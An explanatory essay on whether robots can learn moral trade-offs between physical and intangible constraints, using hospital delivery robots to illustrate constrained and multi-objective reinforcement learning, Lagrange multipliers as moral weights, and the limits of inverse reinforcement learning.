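# Can robots learn moral trade-offs from physical and intangible constraints?

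## What it means for a robot to discover a moral trade-off

A moral trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one good means getting less of another, and at least one of the two matters morally. Robots that work among people face such choices all day, most of them small. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines could act in morally acceptable ways, have long asked how a designer should settle these choices in advance. With machine learning, a robot might instead work out an acceptable balance itself from examples, people's reactions or practice.

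At two in the morning, a hospital nurse orders antibiotics from the pharmacy, and a robot sets off to deliver them. The robot must arrive on time, hit nothing on the way and keep enough charge to return to its dock. It should also avoid waking patients, looking into open rooms or pushing ahead of people at the lift. The shortest route runs through a ward where everyone is asleep.

MultiCare Health System in Tacoma, Washington, introduced a 300-pound delivery robot called Moxi in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025, according to the trade-press article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Nurses called the robots "annoying" and said they "got in the way", while administrators objected to the cost. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that a nurse at a hospital in the Seattle suburb of Puyallup saw Moxi get lost in the corridors and call for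 help at the lift buttons. A better map would help a robot find its way but would do much less to keep it out of nurses' way.

### Physical and intangible constraints

A physical constraint is a limit that comes from the robot's body or surroundings, and sensors can in principle detect the effect of breaching it. Examples include limits on battery charge and collisions. Engineers routinely specify such limits precisely. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a robot fleet on 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Each robot in their main experiment has a 4 kWh battery, uses 0.025 kWh per minute of a mission and recharges after any mission that leaves it at 25 per cent charge or less. The model also makes robots and staff queue for the same lifts, but it leaves out encounters with pedestrians.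 That is a fair simplification for a study of dispatch, though it shows which limits engineers model first.

An intangible constraint is a limit set by norms, rights or expectations, such as those concerning privacy, courtesy, promises and fairness. A robot can learn that it has breached one only from people or from what they have written. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 studies of hospital employees and robots, found that staff complained about noise and worried that talking robots would breach confidentiality. Participants in the discussions recorded in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* asked what might pass through a care robot's cameras and microphones, and mentioned private conversations and photographs of patients' intimate areas.

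"Intangible constraint" is not a standard technical term. Researchers use several others, and none of them covers quite the same ground:

- Psychologists and machine ethicists speak of norms.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write of "implicit constraints", the limits that experts respect without stating them. Their example is the gap a driver keeps when merging on a motorway, which varies with traffic and weather. That limit is unwritten, but it is physical.
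- *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) reserves "hard constraints" for what the task needs in order to succeed and "soft constraints" for how a person would like the robot to behave along the way.
- Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, contrast physical safety, which they define as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of physical states, with "semantic safety", the common-sense limits that depend on what things are and what people use them for. A robot should not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The harm there is choking, which is as physical as a collision.

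The term "physical constraint" has a more settled meaning. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) uses it for collision avoidance and for joint and velocity limits, and contrasts these with semantic safety.

Many real cases involve both physical and intangible constraints. A robot can measure its noise to the decibel with a microphone, but what makes the noise wrong is not physical. A hum that nobody notices at noon is an imposition at two in the morning outside the room of someone who has just fallen asleep. Similarly, a robot that reads out a patient's name and prescription breaches confidentiality even at a comfortable volume. A clock can measure how late a delivery is, but the harm depends on whether the box holds antibiotics or clean towels.

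Lifts best show how physical and intangible constraints mix, because they have a physical capacity and somebody also has to go first. One nurse in the review by Rasmussen and colleagues ended up in the hospital basement with a patient fresh from recovery because a robot's lift call had overridden hers, and she had to wait there until the robot had finished. A photograph reproduced by Siwek and Świetlicka shows service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut with a sign that reads "Robot Has Priority". The two hospitals may have much the same machinery, but their norms differ. Sinha and colleagues conclude that physical and semantic safety lie on a spectrum, along which judgments depend increasingly on context and harm arrives later. That seems right, and it means that physical and intangible constraints are better thought of as two components of the same limit than as separate categories.

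### What a sensor can register

The distinction matters because a robot can detect a collision on its own. When it drives into a bed, a bumper switch closes, the wheel motors draw more current and the robot stops. A simulator can compute the same contact, so a learning system can crash ten thousand times overnight and improve with nobody watching.

Now suppose the robot's camera sweeps past an open door and records a patient undressing. The battery drains at the same rate as before, the wheels turn and the antibiotics arrive on time. Sinha and colleagues mention a real incident from 2020, when a Roomba robot vacuum recorded a woman on the toilet. A robot like this cannot learn from its own measurements that such an image differs in importance from an image of a chair unless a person reacts, judges the behaviour afterwards or has already written about similar cases.

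The camera captures the patient, and software can recognise an undressed person, but nothing in the pixels marks recording her as wrong. Better cameras will not solve this problem, because the robot lacks an error signal more than it lacks perception.

Courtesy is harder still, because a robot can record rudeness as success. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in public transit spaces, found that the robots were good at avoiding collisions and that people stepped out of the way or walked around them and carried on. A robot that measures only distance and travel time would record each of these encounters as a clear path. The study argues that avoiding collisions is not enough for a robot to fit into the social life of a place. *From Words to Safety* (2025) found a similar problem in an experiment with stated limits, where a safety filter that used only geometry very rarely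 respected the semantic limits in its test scenarios.

People's reactions can fill some of the gap. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes how children watch how people react when someone breaks a pattern. They take a severe reaction as a sign of a strict rule, and a mild reaction or none as a sign of a habit of convenience. A robot could in principle do the same, though Malle thought it would find judging the strength of a reaction much harder than spotting regularities. Night work makes this harder still, because a sleeping patient doesn't react when the camera films their room.

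The asymmetry is limited. A sensor can detect that the robot has hit something, and perhaps how hard, but not how much worse it is to hit a patient's foot than a laundry cart. A flat battery at least enforces a limit by stopping the robot. For nearly everything else, including physical breaches, the robot can learn from its surroundings what happened, but people have to specify how much it matters.

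### From reward to moral weight

Most work on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy can be as simple as "Take the ward corridor by day and the service corridor after ten" or as complex as a neural network with millions of parameters that turns camera images into wheel speeds. A reward function scores each step of behaviour, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest total score.

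Suppose that the designers subtract one point for every minute a delivery takes and *w* points for every patient the robot wakes. (The numbers here are invented.) The route through the ward takes four minutes and carries a one-in-ten chance of waking somebody. The service corridor takes seven minutes and wakes nobody. The expected totals are

ward: −4 − 0.1*w*  service corridor: −7

and the ward comes out ahead whenever 0.1*w* is less than 3, that is, whenever *w* is less than 30. With *w* at 20 the trained robot goes through the ward. With *w* at 50 it goes round.

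The number *w* is a moral weight, which is how much of one good a system gives up to gain or protect one unit of a morally relevant good. Here, it is how many minutes of delivery time the robot gives up for each undisturbed patient. A person or process has to determine its value, and leaving sleep out of the reward function is equivalent to setting *w* to zero.

Designers can also rule out a trade-off altogether. A hard constraint is a limit that the robot may never break, whatever the gain, such as a ban on driving through the ward between ten and six. It is easy to check, but it applies even when the robot is carrying antibiotics for a patient with sepsis and three minutes matter. A soft constraint is a limit that the robot may break at a stated penalty, as with the *w* points above. Liu and colleagues define the two slightly differently, using a cost and a threshold. If the threshold equals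 the lowest cost that any course of behaviour could incur, the constraint is hard. If the threshold is higher, the constraint is soft, and the robot may exceed it on some trips as long as the average cost stays below it. "No more than one woken patient a month, on average" would be soft in this sense. It has no stated penalty, but it implies one, called a Lagrange multiplier.

Each weight in a trade-off applies to a feature, which is a measured property of a situation, such as the distance to the nearest person or the sound level at a bedroom door. Turning an intangible constraint into a feature is often the decisive step, and a person usually does it. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot built for the residential buildings of Toyota Woven City and intended to be safe, smooth and polite. In the user study, the robot slowed or stopped 1.2 metres from people, a distance taken from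 earlier research on social distance and on how near people like a robot to come. This made politeness something a sensor could check, but it also narrowed its meaning, because a robot can keep 1.2 metres away from everyone and still block a doorway.

### Where the moral information could come from

If the robot's surroundings do not supply the weights, they must come from a training signal, which is information given to the learning system about which behaviour is better. Several kinds of signal could supply them.

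- Designers can set the rewards themselves, as in the example of the two corridors.
- They or the users can state limits and leave the robot to do as well as it can within them.
- A night porter can wheel the trolley round while the robot records, which yields demonstrations, recorded examples of someone doing the task; inverse reinforcement learning then works back from these to a reward function that would explain them.
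- A nurse can put a hand on the moving robot and push it away from a bed, and the system can treat the push as a correction.
- Patients, staff or outsiders can judge behaviour, by marking a trip as acceptable or by saying which of two trips was better.
- Text holds an enormous number of remarks about what people find rude, cruel or unfair, and a neural network trained on it can apply some of them to a new scene.

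The last route saves users a good deal of work. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, a system that infers limits from what the robot sees while it drives, so users don't have to list them beforehand. The moral content still comes from people, but indirectly, and it is harder to identify which people.

These options cut across an older contrast in machine ethics. In 2005 Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down approaches, in which people program ethical rules or theories into the machine, from bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns from cases, and from hybrids of the two. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, used the scheme to sort 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or described in detail. Programmed rules make behaviour predictable, but they can conflict, and they grow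 longer with each exception. For example, "do not enter the ward at night" soon needs a clause for emergencies, then one for a blocked service corridor. A machine that learns from cases can pick up preferences that nobody managed to put into words, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail on unfamiliar cases. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, treat the contrast as a continuum and argue for the middle, where a system learns but people supply explicit principles. The delivery robot would probably belong in the middle too, because even when it learns *w* from data, someone has decided that it should count woken patients.

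### Three questions in one

Whether a robot can "discover" a moral trade-off is three separate questions, and evidence on one does not apply to the next.

Demonstrations are direct evidence of what people do, but if the night porters chat in the corridor and let the doors bang, a robot that learns faithfully from them will pick up a low value for sleep. Some norms hardly show in behaviour at all. Malle points out that watching for regularities fails when the regularity is the absence of an action, or when the learner has never been in the setting where the norm applies. A thousand recordings of porters not reading the charts at the ends of beds would not show that reading them is wrong, because the porters may simply have had no reason to read them. Malle argues that somebody has to teach such norms by showing, telling or demanding.

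A robot needs people's judgments to learn what they approve of, and what it learns depends on whose judgments it gets. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, summarises an ethnographic study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of one delivery robot in two parts of a hospital. The acute internal medicine ward hardly tolerated the robot, partly because it interrupted the ward's work, while the obstetrics unit responded differently. A robot trained on approval from one of them would apply the wrong weights in the other. Sinha and colleagues are concerned with this kind of approval when they say that alignment is about whether a robot should do something "in the eyes of a stakeholder".

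Whether a robot has learned what is right is hard to test. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, which settles whether software has labelled it correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether objective moral values exist, and even those who believe in them agree that finding out what is permissible is a different kind of task from recognising an animal. Tennant and colleagues, like most technical researchers, leave the question of which values a machine should have outside the scope of their work. An experiment can show that a robot's *w* of 30 matches what the night staff say it should be. A larger survey might find that the patients, who were asleep when the robot went by, would have said 300, but it could not establish which figure is correct.

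## How stated limits become moral weights

Most hospital managers could set a limit on the disturbance they will tolerate in a night, even though few could say how many minutes of delivery time one undisturbed patient is worth. Reinforcement learning can calculate the weight *w* from that limit, so nobody has to choose it. The trained robot still uses *w* to trade delivery time against disturbance.

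### Rewards, costs and budgets

Researchers usually model a learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The model lists the states the robot can be in, the actions open to it, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a budget. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual problem: among the policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget, find the one with the highest expected total reward. With a single cost, that is

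maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, *d* is the budget, E takes the average over everything chance might do, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

A delivery robot could have one cost for battery charge and another for disturbance. The formula treats them alike once somebody has written a function for disturbance.

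The formula limits only averages, so a hospital robot could respect a cap on average disturbance by waking the same patient every night. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several learners on a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal safely. One standard constrained learner had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per run, but in the worst tenth of its runs the cost was 51 or more. A method designed to keep every run within the limit reduced the mean to 0.22 with hardly any loss of performance on the task.

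### How a learner finds the price

To solve the constrained problem, a learner folds the limit into the reward. Write R for a policy's expected reward and C for its expected cost. The Lagrangian is

L = R − λ(C − d)

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward function that pays r − λc at every step, so λ does the same job as the weight *w* in the example of the two hospital routes. The difference is that the learner adjusts λ itself. It runs its current policy for a while, compares the cost with the budget, and updates the multiplier:

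new λ = old λ + η(C − d), but never below zero

Here η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the robot is over budget and falls when it is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". Researchers have since applied this kind of constrained training to vision-language-action models, the neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

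A small example, with invented numbers, shows the price forming. A robot crosses a 60-metre corridor at a constant speed of *v* metres per second, which takes 60/*v* seconds. It causes a disturbance of *v*², because a faster robot makes more noise, and the hospital caps disturbance at *d*. The robot should cross as quickly as the cap allows, so the learner minimises

60/v + λ(v² − d)

A slight increase in speed saves time at a rate of 60/*v*² and adds to the penalty at a rate of 2λ*v*. At the best speed these are equal, which gives

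λ = 30/v³

If the cap is 1, the robot can travel at 1 metre per second and λ is 30, so slightly lowering the cap adds travel time at a rate of 30 seconds per unit of disturbance. If the hospital raises the cap to 2.25, the robot can travel at 1.5 metres per second and λ falls to about 8.9. These rates apply only to small changes in the cap. Raising it from 1 to 1.01 saves about 0.3 seconds, consistent with a λ of 30, but raising it from 1 to 2 saves only 17.6 seconds, because each further increase saves less time.

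A learner can reach the weight of 30 without knowing the formula. Suppose λ starts at 10. The best speed at that weight is 1.44 metres per second, which causes a disturbance of 2.08, about twice the cap. With a step size of 10, λ rises to 20.8 and the robot slows to 1.13 metres per second. It slows to 1.08 on the next round and gradually settles at 1 as λ approaches 30. If λ had started at 50, the robot would have first moved at 0.84 metres per second and λ would have fallen.

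A large step size can make λ overshoot. With a step of 60, the first correction would take λ from 10 to about 75, and the robot would crawl at 0.74 metres per second until λ came back down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that such overshoot and oscillation cause learners to break their limits during training. The ordinary update responds to the breaches that have built up so far. Borrowing from control engineering, they added terms for the size of the present breach and for how fast it is changing. Their method set a new best result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. However, the tests in *Saute RL* found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian learner, even after extensive tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a newer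 controller for the same problem, but tests it only in simulation, where oscillation does no harm beyond wasting computing time. On a real ward, every round above 1 metre per second would disturb somebody.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the right multipliers, the weights placed on the limits, give exactly the best total reward achievable under those limits. This holds even though the problem is not convex, meaning that a learner could get stuck at a solution that is only better than those nearby. Their proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. It examines how the best achievable reward changes as the limits tighten or loosen. Any two policies can be blended into one that divides its time between states and actions in intermediate proportions,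 so the curve of best rewards is concave. The multiplier is the slope of that curve at the chosen limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) credits the result for standard constrained problems to Altman's 1999 work, and develops a method that does not rely on it for cases where the model of the surroundings is uncertain.

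### What the price depends on

The corridor example shows that a learner can find the weight a limit implies, but that this weight is a poor measure of how much quiet matters. When the hospital raised the cap from 1 to 2.25, the weight fell by more than two thirds, although the patients slept no more soundly and needed their sleep just as much. Whoever set the cap also determined the weight, probably without knowing it.

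The multiplier also depends on the building. In a corridor 120 metres long, with the cap still at 1, it is 60. It has doubled because slowing down adds more time over a longer distance, not because patients in the longer building deserve twice the consideration. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the general point that suitable penalties depend on how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, which the learner usually doesn't know in advance.

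A weight learned in one building may therefore not transfer to another. If engineers copied the weight of 30 from the short corridor to the long one without adjusting it, the robot would travel at 1.26 metres per second and cause a disturbance of about 1.59, well over the limit. A hospital that thinks every patient is entitled to quiet will want the same limit everywhere, which makes the weight vary from building to building. One that wants to balance quiet against fast deliveries will want the same weight everywhere, which lets the disturbance vary. The mathematics works either way and gives no reason to prefer one approach.

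Some simulation results point in the same direction. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an upper bound on the multiplier in each of five simulated tasks. The bound is the largest tested value up to which the learner keeps more than 75 per cent of the reward it earns with no penalty. People chose the 75 per cent threshold, and applying it to all five tasks gave bounds of 1, 30, 10, 10 and 30, a thirtyfold range. These are upper bounds, not the multipliers themselves, and some of the variation may only reflect the units in which each task measures reward and cost.

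A multiplier of zero is the easiest to misread. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes a motion planner for automated driving in which each state has its own multiplier. According to the paper, the multiplier is zero when the limit is not restricting the vehicle, finite when the vehicle is right at the limit, and infinite when the limit cannot be met. If the corridor robot's motors could manage only 0.8 metres per second, it would never reach the cap, and the multiplier for quiet would be zero. Someone inspecting the trained system might conclude that it gives sleep no weight, when in fact the robot doesn't have to slow down to protect sleep.

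With several limits, the multipliers also imply exchange rates between the limited quantities. Suppose the multiplier is 5 seconds per watt-hour for the battery limit and 30 seconds per unit of disturbance for the quiet limit. At the margin, the robot treats one unit of disturbance as equivalent to 6 watt-hours. In a sense the robot has discovered this trade-off between a physical and an intangible constraint, but only as a by-product of two limits that different people may have set for unrelated reasons.

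### Weighted sums, priority orderings and thresholds

Designers can combine goals in other ways, and their choice affects which compromises a robot can reach. Imagine that a third route through the hospital opens, past the day room, and the designers score each route by its time and the disturbance it causes. A weighted sum adds *w* minutes to a route's time for each unit of disturbance and picks the route with the lowest total. A strict priority ordering picks the route that does best on the more important goal and uses the other goal only to break ties. A threshold rules out every route above a cap on disturbance and picks the fastest of the rest.

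| Route | Minutes | Disturbance | Weighted sum picks it if | Strict priority picks it if | Threshold picks it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 4 | 10 | *w* is below 1/3 | speed comes first | the cap is 10 or more |
| Past the day room | 6 | 5 | never | never | the cap is at least 5 but below 10 |
| Service corridor | 7 | 1 | *w* is above 1/3 | quiet comes first | the cap is at least 1 but below 5 |

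The day-room route is a reasonable compromise. It is faster than the service corridor and halves the disturbance on the ward, and many hospitals would probably choose it. But it beats the ward route only when *w* is above 0.4 and the service corridor only when *w* is below 0.25, so no weight selects it. A designer who tried one weight after another would see the robot switch from the ward to the service corridor and might never learn that the day-room route existed.

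This is consistent with Paternain and colleagues' result that weights and limits produce the same set of best trade-offs, because their result allows policies that choose at random. A robot that goes through the ward on four nights out of nine and uses the service corridor on the others causes an average disturbance of 5 and takes an average of 5.7 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the day-room route. On averages alone, the day-room route is worse. But it is the same every night, and patients may well prefer that to four bad nights in nine.

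Even where random choice is acceptable, a weight may fail to produce it. When *w* is exactly 1/3, the ward and the service corridor have the same total, so the learner has no reason to alternate between them in any particular proportion. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with the same flaw. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The two regions could be wards that a robot watches over, and the third place its dock. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem. But if the reward for time on the wards is higher than for time at the dock, the best policy is to stay on one ward forever. If it is lower, the robot returns to the dock at every other step, which leaves at most a quarter of its time for each ward. If the reward is the same in all three places, every policy scores equally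 well, including those that don't meet the time requirements.

Their solution is to let the multipliers keep changing after training. The robot learns a policy for every combination of multipliers, which then rise and fall as it works. If the robot neglects a ward, the value of going there rises steadily until it does. They proved that this method meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible result. Any one set of these weights therefore describes the robot's behaviour only at a given moment.

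Strict priorities are attractive where one goal should come before another. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the next. It uses Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example, and notes that such a ranking generally can't be written as a single reward function in any straightforward way. But policies rarely tie exactly on the first reward, so the second rarely affects the choice. A robot that put people's sleep strictly first would take an hour's detour to reduce the chance of waking someone by one in a million.

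In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) combine priorities with thresholds, so that once an important goal has reached a satisfactory level, the next one begins to count. This is closer to how people usually talk ("quiet enough, now hurry up"), but it is harder to learn. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which does not apply here. It breaks the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Earlier algorithms for these problems had no guarantees, and some never reached the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new method, but they claim only that the new method has the potential to solve the theoretical problem.

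Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) give another argument for explicit limits in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. They imagine a care robot that serves three patients' rooms and has to choose between answering a request and recharging. Even if designers make the reward for reviving a patient larger than the penalty for a flat battery, the robot may get a higher expected total by leaving a patient who needs reviving. This could happen if it has enough charge to revive the patient but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and it expects several more emergencies later. Baum and colleagues argue that the robot should stay, and that even people who disagree about the ethics should not build a robot that leaves, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it again. They propose ranked moral principles that forbid some actions outright.

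A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could answer that lost trust is a bad result and should be counted as one. Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a complete moral agent that could foresee such effects. Today's robots cannot foresee them, so the case for fixed principles is stronger in practice than in theory.

### Whether one number can carry moral reasons

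All of these methods need scores for the things that matter, and most of them add those scores together. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) defended this approach in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. Their ideal learner tries to maximise a single "true" ethical utility function that it cannot see directly but learns about from what it observes. Asking people questions is therefore part of the task, and worth doing when the answer is likely to improve later decisions.

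They illustrated the idea with "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd problem from earlier work by Armstrong. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else is worth 0. The expected values are

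bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
ask, then act on the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

So the agent asks, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible. If the companion were out of the room, the best remaining policy would be to kill, because this reward function has no penalty for killing by mistake. The agent's caution depends entirely on the numbers its designers wrote down. If they had set a penalty of 10 for that mistake, the value of killing would fall to −3.5 and the agent would bake.

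Their other example, "Burning Room", is closer to robotics. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The direct route is quick but dangerous, and the long one avoids the fire. Asking the owner lowers the robot's score by half a point. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask, but by their published values asking and taking the long route are surprisingly close. The long route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. If the two preferences are equally likely, asking first is worth at most 5.6. Asking is better only if the robot thinks there is more than a 62.5 per cent chance that the owner cares more about the object.

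In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticise this kind of model using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how morality, self-interest and other standards are structured. They point out that in one state of Cake or Death, killing three people is by definition the morally best action. They also argue that the agent's good behaviour is incidental, since it asks only because asking has the highest expected reward. The objection about killing may be unfair to a toy problem, and Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that the example may be a joke or may only represent what the agent thinks possible.

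Their more general objection is that a single reward lets an action be good or bad in only one respect, even though an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. Going for a run, for example, is uncomfortable but healthy. A single reward also treats moral reasons as quantities that always add up, whereas philosophers generally think that promises, harms and other reasons differ in kind.

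In the earlier hospital example, setting *w* to 30 gives the ward route a score of −4 − 0.1 × 30 = −7, the same as the service corridor. A learner that receives only the total cannot distinguish a slow trip that disturbs nobody from a quick one that risks waking a patient. People keep the competing considerations separate even after they have decided. Someone who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend because they are saving a drowning child has acted rightly, but the promise still matters, and Knoks and Slavkovik note that it helps explain why an apology seems called for. A constrained learner avoids part of this objection because it measures each cost separately before applying the multipliers, although it still chooses its actions by the total.

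Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each action a separate reward for each goal. The learner looks for the Pareto set, which contains the policies that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. All three routes in the table belong to this set if the robot has to stick to one route. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, favour this approach because it keeps the trade-offs visible, whereas a single reward can hide them.

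Knoks and Slavkovik agree that this is an improvement, since separate rewards can stand for separate moral reasons. They discuss work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who rank several values and have the agent maximise them in order. But the ranking is the same in every situation. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise, but the promise might matter more than a slight benefit to the child. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also include the agent's own task among its ethical values, under the name "achievement". For a delivery robot, that would mean putting punctuality on the same list as privacy. Achievement can never rank first, but it can rank above other values, so the agent may sometimes put its task ahead of a moral concern.

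In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) uses rules instead of numbers for the moral part of the decision. Her simulated delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge where it might push someone into the river and where people sometimes fall in on their own. The robot starts without moral rules. When it ignores someone in the water, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a corresponding rule. Further feedback teaches it which rule takes priority when it cannot follow both. Early tests went well, but the judge was a program with fixed rules, and Dargasz lists the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as one of the difficulties. For example, a rule that puts rescue first does not settle how likely a rescue must be to succeed to justify pushing someone off the bridge.

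Keeping the goals separate therefore leaves the designer with much of the original problem. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that moral goals usually have no common scale and that the choice of one policy from the Pareto set remains "fundamentally underdetermined". They also wonder whether any such method can avoid eventually turning ethical guidance back into a single reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, likewise treat how to make principled trade-offs between competing, incomparable reward functions as an open question. A multi-objective learner could show a hospital the time and disturbance for each of the three routes, but someone would still have to choose a route, after an earlier decision to measure disturbance and leave out privacy.

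## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about moral weights

Experienced hospital staff balance quick deliveries against quiet nights, and a robot could learn that balance by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. The robot can then use that reward function in places where nobody has demonstrated anything, and with a body different from theirs. In the blog post *AI Ethics* (2017), Kasenberg gives the example of a robot on wheels that learns from a person on legs.

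### One nurse and one detour

Suppose a nurse carries supplies along a ward every night. The direct route is 10 metres long and passes a sleeping patient, while a detour of 14 metres avoids him. If she dislikes passing the patient as much as walking an extra *w* metres, she treats the direct route as 10 + *w* metres long and the detour as 14. The weight *w* is now in metres rather than minutes, but its role is the same as before.

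A nurse who always takes the detour must have a *w* above 4, but it could be 5 or 500, and filming her for more nights wouldn't narrow it down.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the general problem that many reward functions make the same observed behaviour the best available. One of these is always a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviours equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, and added a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favours reward functions that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

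For the nurse, the separation rule picks the largest weight the designer allows, because each extra metre of *w* makes the direct route look worse. A strong enough penalty on large weights reduces the answer to 4. Both rules produce a definite number, but neither bases it on how much she cares about the patient's sleep.

Oddly, it helps if she is less consistent. Suppose she takes the detour nine times in ten. Researchers often assume that people choose by a logistic model, in which mistakes are more common when the options are close in cost:

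P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*w* − 4)))

The consistency parameter β measures how reliably she picks the option she prefers. At zero she might as well toss a coin. Setting the probability to 0.9 and solving for the weight gives

*w* = 4 + (ln 9)/β ≈ 4 + 2.2/β

| Assumed β | Weight that fits nine detours in ten | Predicted share of detours if the detour were 16 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4 m | 77% |
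| 1 | 6.2 m | 55% |
| 2 | 5.1 m | 14% |

The same recordings therefore give a weight of 5.1 or 8.4 metres, depending on an assumption about her errors. The last column suggests that the researchers could work out both *w* and β by also watching her on a ward where the detour is 16 metres, provided that the logistic model is right and she is equally consistent in both places. Those assumptions may not hold. If she took the direct route only when she was carrying something urgent, the model would treat deliberate choices as errors.

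### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. They found that even when the demonstrator follows a logistic-type model and the observer knows β, two kinds of change to the reward function do not change behaviour.

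One is potential shaping. Suppose somebody adds 5 points to the reward for entering a ward and subtracts 5 for leaving it. Any trip that starts and ends outside the ward gains 5 and loses 5, so the nurse has no reason to walk differently. In general, a designer can give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*) and replace the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s′* with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the best behaviour stays the same. An engineer who read the altered function might conclude that the nurse likes wards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and shows that the reward can also take any value in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

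The other change matters more for moral weights. Suppose that walking past the patient wakes him one time in ten, and that the inferred penalty is 6.2 metres per pass. The nurse might put a penalty of 62 metres on waking him, or 6.2 metres on every pass whether he wakes or not, perhaps because she thinks it rude to walk through. Both give the same average penalty per pass, so she behaves the same way in either case. Suppose the hospital then lays a carpet that reduces the chance of waking him to one in a hundred. If she minds waking him, the average penalty drops to 0.62 metres and she should take the direct route, but if she minds the intrusion, she should keep taking the detour.

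Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's likely outcomes differ between where a robot is trained and where it is used, the learned reward for that action can be essentially anything. The result applies to reward functions that depend on an action's outcome, such as a penalty for waking somebody.

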